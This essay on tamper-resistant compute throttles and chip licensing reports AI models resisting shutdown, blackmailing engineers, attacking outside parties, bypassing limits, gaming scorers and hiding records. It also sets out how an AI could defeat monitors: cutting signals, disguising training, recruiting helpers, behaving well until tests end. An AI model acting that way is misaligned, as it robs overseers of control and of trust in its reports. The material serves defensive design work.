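# Making AI compliance throttles resistant to tampering by the AI they govern

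## Compliance throttles and the parties they must withstand

A compliance throttle slows or stops an AI system's computing when a monitor finds that the system has broken a rule, or when nobody renews its permission to run. Large AI models depend on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the models' arithmetic at high speed. Whoever controls the accelerators can therefore slow or stop the model without its cooperation.

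Some throttles are administrative, such as a cloud company suspending a customer's account, and some are physical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness, and finds that account suspension is widely used while off-switches inside the chip still need research and development. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that take away part of a chip's memory resources while it runs, which slows an AI down without shutting off the whole chip. So far they have tested the idea in simulation.

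The governed system is the AI whose computing can be restricted. The compliance monitor is the component that observes this AI and determines whether it is following the rules. The throttle, in the narrow sense, is the component that reduces or cuts off the AI's computing based on the monitor's finding.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a company rents 64 accelerators from a cloud provider and uses them to run an AI agent that maintains the company's software. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, writing and running programs as it goes. The company has permission to run the agent but not to train new models. The agent then starts a training run on most of the accelerators, perhaps only because a specialised model would finish the task sooner.

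The compliance monitor takes as evidence its readings of how much arithmetic the chips are doing and how much data they exchange over the network between them. The pattern fits training, so the monitor returns a verdict that the rules have been breached. It sends a signal, a digitally signed order, to the throttle on each accelerator. The throttle checks the signature and cuts the chip to a fraction of its normal speed. In the morning an official at the regulator reviews the case and decides whether to restore full speed or stop the agent altogether. The authority behind the mechanism consists of the official's right to decide and the cryptographic keys that put the decision into effect.

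The chain can fail at any of five places: evidence, verdict, signal, throttle and authority. Evidence fails when the readings are wrong or incomplete. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already count their own operations, but the counters exist for debugging and firmware interfaces expose them, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile party. Accurate readings can still produce a wrong verdict if the rule has a gap or if the agent makes its training run look like ordinary work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes this disguise among the attacks a designer should expect.

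Someone can forge or block the signal that triggers the throttle. Ma and Forzani expect both AI models and hostile people to try to intercept or block triggers that come from outside the chip, and they require cryptographic validation of every trigger. Validation stops forged triggers but not the blocking of real ones. The throttle itself fails if the trigger arrives but the chip doesn't slow down. Ma and Forzani try to prevent this by giving the throttling circuits no interface that software can see.

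Authority over a throttle fails when someone who is unauthorized, or who never wanted the rule, holds a valid key. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would place a small, auditable "guarantee processor" between each accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who would set the processor's rules, which could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner alone sets them, the hardware gives no protection against the owner.

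Most published designs cover only part of this chain. Ma and Forzani deliberately separate detection from enforcement and work only on enforcement, so a good result for their circuits does not show whether the monitor would have detected the training run.

### When the monitor goes silent

In the example, the monitor's machine might crash, or someone might disconnect it. If the throttle waits for a stop order, the agent then keeps running at full speed, so the easiest attack is to cut the line. A throttle that fails closed stops the governed system when the monitor breaks or stops sending signals. The usual way to get this behaviour is to make the chip depend on a signed permission, or licence, that expires and must be renewed. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless the operator installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for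 example every three months.

Failing closed is different from failing safe. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage to resources, property and life but might still cause a security compromise. A fire door that unlocks in a power cut is fail-safe in this sense, but it may also let burglars in.

Failing closed loses work, because large clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Monitoring equipment would add more faults. A throttle that treated every missed message as a breach would halt honest customers' work over a loose cable, so designers will want a grace period. But an agent that silences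 the monitor can compute unobserved until the grace period ends, which is ten minutes if permissions last ten minutes and up to three months if they last three months.

### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of those people wrote and ran their own programs. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the machine and everyone allowed to use it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained that such a barrier is no use against a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can attack the controls by programming. An AI agent on rented accelerators is in much the same position, because it has legitimate access and its job is to write programs.

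The study's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that the monitor always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

"Always invoked" means that no path bypasses the check. Anderson reasoned that any exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. In the running example, the condition fails if the agent can start jobs through a maintenance interface that sends the monitor no readings, or if it has a password for accelerators at another provider.

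Recent designs for controlling agents show how hard the condition is to establish. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) sits on the host computer and handles every input and output event in both directions, since a monitor placed where the agent requests its tools would see only the actions the agent declares. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The proofs cover the gate itself. Whether every action reaches it depends on the operating system, which is configured to refuse all network connections from the agent's tools except the one to the gate. An agent that gained control of the operating system could presumably lift that restriction without invalidating the proofs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explicitly lists complete coverage, protection of the verifier and the absence of other paths as assumptions about the deployment.

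In the study's second volume, Anderson's "tamperproof" requirement rules out alteration both by program and by hand, so a monitor fails it if the agent can rewrite the monitor's settings or a technician can swap its circuit board. The requirement also disqualifies some popular safeguards as reference monitors, such as a written instruction to the agent not to train models. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that such rules reach the model in the same input as the untrusted data they should control, and that this data can override them. Using a second AI model as the monitor helps only partly, because it still receives text that the agent controls.

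The requirement of small size comes from past failures. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check while the operating system was running. Even if the operating system counted as the security mechanism, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and teams hired to break in kept succeeding. In Anderson's view, even a failed break-in would have left the system's security unknown.

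In the example, the circuit that checks a signature and lowers a speed limit can be small enough to meet this requirement. The monitor that has to recognise forbidden training among thousands of legitimate programs may well be a large neural network, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. The throttle would then reliably enforce the monitor's decisions even when they were wrong.

Engineers call everything that has to work the trusted computing base, which NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. In the example, they include the monitor's program and whatever it runs on, the chip's counters, the signature check and the store that holds the signing key.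 The agent's own software has to stay outside the trusted computing base so that its misbehavior can't affect the outcome.

Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the computer identifies its users correctly, guards protect the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works. These assumptions were reasonable for a military computer centre, but they may not hold for a compliance throttle, which has to send its orders over a network to chips in a building that may belong to the party it restrains.

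### The layers of a computer

How much of the trusted computing base an attacker can reach depends on which layer of the computer each part is in. Each layer can generally read or change the layers above it.

The top layer is applications, which include the agent's software and the programs it writes. The operating system sits below and shares memory, files and network connections among them. In a rented data centre, there is usually a hypervisor beneath the operating system that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The customer controls the virtual machine, and the cloud provider controls the hypervisor. The next layer is firmware, the low-level code inside each device, such as the accelerator or the network card. On devices with secure boot, firmware runs only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which makes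 it much harder to replace than ordinary software. The bottom layer is the chip, whose circuits nobody can rewrite by sending it code.

Anyone who controls the operating system can tamper with a monitor that runs as an application, and anyone who controls the hypervisor can tamper with a monitor in the operating system. Secure enclaves, regions of a processor that hardware isolates from other software, are meant to protect a monitor even from the layers below it. A lower layer is also safe from the software above it only if it has no flaws. A programming error in the hypervisor, for example, can let a program escape its virtual machine.

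### Three adversaries

An AI with only software access is the adversary closest to Anderson's malicious user. Ma and Forzani assume that such an AI can run code, modify the low-level programs that drive its own computations and interact with the operating system, but cannot change the circuits. Its great advantage is scale, because an exploitable error on one machine probably exists on every machine of the same type. Even without such an error, the AI shapes the evidence by choosing its own workload.

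An AI that has persuaded or deceived people with physical access can do more. The helper may be a sympathiser, or a technician who believes the repair request is genuine. That person can carry out physical tasks for the AI and perhaps give it an administrator's password. The AI is limited by the number of people involved, because each one can become suspicious or talk. Petrie and Aarne make the same observation about companies that cheat, where the fear of whistleblowers keeps the number of participants small, though dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's deception of emissions tests.

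A throttle must also withstand an owner or state that wants to remove it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who openly break a commitment. A state cheating in secret might use hundreds of specialists, and if it helped design or manufacture the hardware, it could plant a weakness there. A state that openly broke its commitment could put thousands of experts to work on its own chips.

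Drawn together from Ma and Forzani, Petrie and Aarne, and Ansari, the reach of each adversary is roughly as follows.

| | AI with software access only | AI with human helpers on site | Owner or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system | Yes, within its permissions or through a flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Hypervisor | Only through a flaw | Yes, if a helper administers it | Yes, if it runs the data centre |
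| Firmware | Only through a flaw or a stolen signing key | The same, plus physical access to a few devices | The same, across whole fleets |
| Chip and board | No | A few boards | Many boards, with laboratory tools; possibly the design itself |
| Rules and keys | Only through a flaw in the systems that hold them | Through a deceived key-holder | May hold them by right |

The sources differ on the bottom right of the table. Petrie and Aarne think that a state in open breach could set up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many accelerators. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor that enters during design or manufacture and spreads through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne also point out that escaping a licensing scheme may require modifying thousands or millions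 of accelerators, whereas stealing data may require modifying only one. An AI trying to get a copy of itself out of the data centre might therefore need only one board and one helper.

This is why "tamper-resistant" means nothing until someone names the adversary. Anderson already put defining the threat before any design. Ansari complains that writing on AI governance tends to treat "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks. The H100's signed firmware and secure boot are a serious obstacle to a company that wants to alter the firmware through software. They do not protect the chip's operation from someone who can physically tamper with it, because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines. Good results on other devices do not carry over to AI chips either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) observes that much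 of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and small microcontrollers, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

How secure a throttle must be also depends on the adversary. Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough when most potential violators would lose more than they gain by circumventing it. Against a covert adversary, visible traces of tampering can be enough, because a company fears a fine and a government fears a scandal. Against an overt one, the hardware has to disable itself before the attack succeeds. These standards were developed with people and institutions in mind, and Ma and Forzani criticise earlier governance proposals for addressing unauthorised humans rather than a frontier model that is already inside. An agent that needs the throttle off only once, long enough to copy itself elsewhere, may lose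 very little when an inspector finds the broken seal a month later.

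## Why a governed AI may have a reason to interfere

An agent that loses little when an inspector finds a broken seal has little reason to leave the seal alone. A short calculation makes the point exact. Let U be what a task is worth to the governed system at full speed, u what it is worth under the throttle, and c what the system has left if it tries to disable the throttle and someone catches it. If interference succeeds with probability p, it is worth pU + (1 − p)c on average, while complying is worth u for certain. Interference therefore pays when

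p > (u − c)/(U − c).

A harsher throttle strengthens an AI's motive to attack it. Suppose a night's work at full speed is worth 100 to the software-maintenance agent on its 64 rented accelerators, and the value is proportional to speed. Suppose also that the operator shuts the agent down if it tampers, so c = 0. A throttle to half speed leaves the agent with 50, so it gains by interfering only if its chance of success is above 50%. A throttle to a fifth of full speed leaves it with 20 and lowers the threshold to 20%. A complete stop leaves it with nothing, so any chance of success is worth taking.

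Criminal law has the same problem. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has no reason to spare the witness. The usual remedy is a heavier penalty for the worse offence, which here means a lower c. A value of −100 would represent an outcome that the agent ranks well below an idle night, such as losing the following weeks' tasks as well.

| Value under the throttle (u) | Threshold if c = 0 | Threshold if c = −100 |
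|---|---|---|
| 50 (half speed) | 50% | 75% |
| 20 (a fifth of full speed) | 20% | 60% |
| 0 (complete stop) | 0% | 50% |

The calculation allows only two results, success and capture, but many attempts would fail without anyone noticing, and the agent could then try again. If s is the chance of success and d the chance of capture, interference is worthwhile for the agent when s/d exceeds (u − c)/(U − u). At a fifth of full speed, with c = 0, that threshold is one quarter. An attempt with only a 2% chance of success is then worthwhile if the chance of capture is below 8%, so logging failed attempts can matter as much as making the throttle hard to tamper with.

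The calculation also assumes that the throttle is already on. An agent considering whether to disable it in advance has to account for the chance that it will come on. If that chance is 10%, and the throttle would cut the agent to a fifth of full speed, leaving the throttle alone is worth 92% of full speed on average, so interference needs a better than 92% chance of success. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 60%. An agent that follows the rules therefore has very little motive to interfere when the monitor is accurate, but frequent false alarms give it one.

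This calculation includes no penalty for interference itself, but an agent may have learned an aversion to tampering. If k is the weight of that aversion, the threshold becomes (u − c + k)/(U − c). Once k reaches U − u, which is 80 for the throttle to a fifth, no chance of success is high enough to make interference worthwhile. Alignment training, which tries to make a model act as its developers intend, can deter interference by raising k, and tamper-resistant hardware can do so by lowering p, the chance of success.

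### Instrumental goals and the off-switch game

The calculation does not depend on the agent caring about its own survival. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. On this view, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. Computing power is also useful for most tasks, so U will usually be larger than u.

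Unlike Omohundro's agents, which know what they want, the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan in a way that prevents the human from stopping it, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, because a rational human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. In general, if V is the plan's uncertain value, waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth the average of max(V, 0), which is never less than the robot can get by deciding for itself.

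The advantage of waiting shrinks when the human makes mistakes. In the same example, waiting is worth 4 if the human chooses wrongly a fifth of the time. If the human errs two-fifths of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for a fallible one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves in general that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Even then, it may still disable the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original paper's assumptions about how beliefs and errors are distributed and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

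With a throttle, the compliance monitor takes the place of the fallible human. An agent that treats its task score as all that people want is like the robot that is certain what people want, and every false alarm gives it more reason to think the monitor gets in the way.

### Corrigibility and tampering incentives

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for an agent that would accept correction even when it was sure of its goal. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and it pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

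Utility indifference, one method that Soares and colleagues examined, makes up for whatever the agent loses in a shutdown by adding the same amount to its score. In the calculation above, this raises u to U, so the threshold becomes 100% and the motive to interfere disappears. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If it were throttled, it would not tamper with the monitor's cable, but it also would not report that the cable had come loose. If the added amount is even slightly too large, the agent has a reason to trigger the shutdown itself. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

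The title of the 2025 paper refers to another approach, non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. An agent with such utilities could rank obedience to a shutdown instruction above every possible gain on its task, which amounts to an infinite k. This would remove the motive to interfere, whatever the odds, provided that training could produce such a preference.

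*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) identifies such motives with a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision to that variable and on to the agent's score. For the maintenance agent, the chain runs from its choice of programs to the monitor's readings, then to the verdict, the throttle, the chips' speed and finally the number of finished jobs. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the readings and the verdict.

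An agent can also control the monitor's verdict by following the rule, so an incentive to control the verdict does not necessarily give it an incentive to cheat. The diagram shows two places where designers can intervene. They can remove the arrows from the agent to the monitor's inner workings, which is the purpose of separate hardware and sealed enclosures. They can also try to remove the arrow from the throttle to the agent's score, but that means making the agent indifferent to being throttled, with the problems that indifference brings. The arrow from the agent's behaviour to the monitor has to stay, because without it the monitor could not detect violations.

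### Whether trained models maximise anything

Training adjusts a language model's parameters until its outputs score well. Nobody writes in a utility function, and the result may be a set of habits that don't follow any single scale of value. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which is different from giving the system the aim of getting reward. If that is right, U, u and c may not refer to anything inside the model.

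Even an AI that isn't maximising anything may interfere with a throttle. If it has learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, it may treat the throttle as another obstacle, without any calculation. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested how far training can take this. It trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model was willing in simulations to tamper with its own reward function, and that it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go as far. The experiment therefore shows what flawed training can produce, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that people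 use.

The exact thresholds no longer hold under this answer to the objection, because a habit of getting past obstacles need not strengthen in proportion to U − u and may depend more on the wording of an instruction than on the odds.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

The best-known direct tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI agents' capabilities. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

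Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the interpretation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. Palisade's results also varied with the wording and position of the instruction, as one would expect if the models were working out which order to follow. But a 97% rate of resistance despite an explicit prohibition is hard to explain by ambiguity alone. The set-up also gave the models about as strong a reason to interfere as the calculation allows, because a shutdown ended the task and nobody punished interference. With u and c nearly equal, the threshold is close to zero.

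Other experiments of that year gave models something closer to a personal stake. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests with fictional dilemmas, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers acknowledged at the time that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Kutasov and colleagues later trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero. Training can evidently strengthen a model's aversion to harmful action, at least in situations like those tested.

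### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with open internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

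Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by replaying the situation in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

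This gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models compared. It gives some support to the view that no single set of preferences governs what a model does. It also makes it harder to measure k by asking the model, since a model that condemns tampering in conversation may still tamper during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outside party. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they didn't try in the other runs.

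| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
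| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column corresponds roughly to the difference between p and k. A model that stops because the attack looks impractical may try when it becomes easier, so the zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks. The zero for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this suspicion or better alignment explained their restraint. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

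Much smaller breaches occurred in less extreme settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The fourth category is the most relevant to throttles because it involves Claude getting around a limit on its own operation. The report gives only examples and categories, so it doesn't show how often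 this happens.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, with results for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent whose job was to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because the measure combines these kinds of conduct, it does not give the probability that a model would attack its monitor. The differences between models still matter to the operator of a throttle, because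 a routine change of model might greatly change how often the governed AI cheats.

The value of c depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, who could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who worked after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejection was a mild penalty, so a high rate of cheating fits the calculation, but the difference between neighbours and non-neighbours fits imitation better. Even a failed attack on a throttle could therefore encourage more attacks if other agents can read about it in a shared work log.

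### Reckless pursuit or a motive to defeat oversight

An AI may interfere with a control because the control keeps it from finishing a task, in which case it stops when the task is over or an easier route appears. It may also want the control removed as an end in itself. It would then interfere even when this did nothing for its current task, and would have reason to hide what it was doing.

Most of the 2026 evidence is of the first kind. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's biased reasoning was probably driven by a push to complete its assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reaches a similar view of four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. It describes recklessness and a bias towards reading evidence in ways that let the model continue, but reports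 no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models for research sabotage and confirmed no cases.

Some evidence points the other way, much of it from staged scenarios. Anthropic published case studies in 2026 of models that followed a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or shaping an evaluation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Many people would approve of this, but Claude still overrode the person in authority because of its own judgement of what was right, and a throttle has to hold against that motive too. The Bureau also noted that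 deliberately constructed scenarios raise questions about what the findings can prove.

The hardest case to classify involves real agents at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to work in isolation had cooperated on ways to fool or tamper with an automated scorer, and had researched how to alter the records of their own work. Concealing evidence from a checker is interference with oversight, but the agents' purpose appears to have been a good score on the assigned exercise, which could explain their conduct without any general hostility to supervision.

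A compliance throttle slows the task the agent is working on, so reckless pursuit of that task is enough to give the agent a reason to interfere. The finding that models mostly pursue their tasks is therefore less reassuring for throttles. Recklessness and a desire to be rid of oversight call for different tests. Operators can probably expose a reckless agent by giving it a blocked task and a weak control. An agent that wants to be rid of oversight would do better to behave well in that test and wait until p is high, which it could do if it can recognise tests.

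## Chips that need a licence to keep running

Offline licensing makes a throttle fail closed, because the chip runs only while its licence lasts. Stopping the chip doesn't require an order that the governed AI could block. If the AI cuts its chip off from outside supervision, the licence will eventually run out and the AI will stop.

### From nonce to halt

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that needs repeated licences to keep running. The chip keeps a usage allowance, the number of operations it may still perform, which is zero when the power comes on. A circuit in the chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of states. If it approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key. The circuit checks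 the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the chip and which can verify signatures but not produce them. If the signature is genuine and the nonce matches, the circuit adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the chip stops until another licence arrives.

The chip sends a new number, the nonce, with every request, so it rejects a copy of last week's licence because the number is wrong. The messages don't need a live connection, hence the name "offline". An owner could send them by email or carry them on a storage device.

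Suppose that each of the 64 accelerators running the maintenance agent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has just received an allowance of 4.32 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough for 12 hours at full speed. An official can stop the agent by not signing the accelerators' next nonces, which doesn't require reaching the chips.

The allowance limits how much computing a chip can do, not how long it can run. At half speed the same allowance lasts a full day, and an idle chip uses none of it. The official therefore knows how much computing the chips can still do after a refusal, but not when they will stop. The allowance rules that Petrie lists also include no upper limit, so if an authoriser signs allowances faster than the chips use them, the chips will build up a reserve.

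Petrie calls the arrangement a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip has to stop when no new licence arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. An AI that controls the network around its own chips could similarly block an "off" signal inside an ordinary data centre.

### Firmware first, circuits later

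*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a design that chipmakers could deploy quickly. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, so accelerators already in use could receive it as an update. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, compared with two to four years for new hardware.

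The design needs three features in the chip. Firmware verification, the signature check in secure boot, prevents an owner from loading firmware that lacks the licence check. Rollback protection uses a version counter that can only go up, so the chip also refuses older signed firmware. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and resists changes from outside, so the chip can store a record of the licences it has used. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has all three, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory is free.

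The chip needs spare memory because this design normally uses serial numbers instead of nonces. Each licence names one chip and carries a number, and the chip accepts it only if the number is higher than the last one it recorded. An accelerator may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for these records. If it has 100, and each licence permanently uses up one, it can accept a new licence only every 18 days on average over a five-year working life. Petrie's sample licence would run out sooner than that, because it grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second uses in just under a week. A chip without suitable memory could instead send a random number each time it starts, as in the nonce scheme.

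All of this protection depends on a single piece of firmware. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the protection, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware, however, would affect every chip that runs the same release.

The embedded design of 2025 replaces the single check with thousands. Each security block is a small circuit with its own random-number generator, signature checker and allowance. It also does a minor but necessary job for the chip, such as routing data to the left or right. Without a licence, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. Signature checking takes up most of the block's area, and a compact published circuit for it needs about 9,000 logic gates. That comes to about 40,000 transistors a block, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's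 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5%.

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one way in, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. If an attacker succeeded on each block 999 times out of 1,000, and a single mistake ruined the chip, the chance of disabling 5,000 blocks, half of those on the chip, would be below 1%.

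This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. That is reasonable for physical damage, but 10,000 copies of one design share every mistake in its logic, and a stolen signing key unlocks them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks would keep a permanent count of licences and need no random numbers, some would use a different type of cryptography, and some would use none. A block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal the 50 bits the block requests. After five years of roughly monthly licences, half the secret might be known, and guessing the missing part of one answer could take about a year at one attempt per second. These blocks would still stop the chip if someone broke the cryptography in the others, though perhaps only after a month.

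If a random nonce repeated, an old licence would work again. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, based on a total of 36 × 10¹² licences. That total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the paper assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day per block for five years, which gives 3.65 × 10¹² licences. The correct chance is therefore about 10⁻²⁶, so a match is even less likely than the paper estimates. The chance that any two of the nonces match is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, provided that the generators are truly random.

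### The price of a short licence

If an authoriser refuses further renewals just after 10,000 accelerators have renewed a 12-hour licence, the chips can still run for 43,200 seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they can perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations in that time, more than the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Shorter licences reduce this total but give the authoriser more work, because every block needs its own signature. The table assumes that each chip has 10,000 blocks, runs at full speed and renews only when its allowance reaches zero.

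| Licence length | Most operations possible after a refusal | Signatures needed per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 167,000 |
| 12 hours | 4.3 × 10²³ | 2,300 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 165 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 39 |

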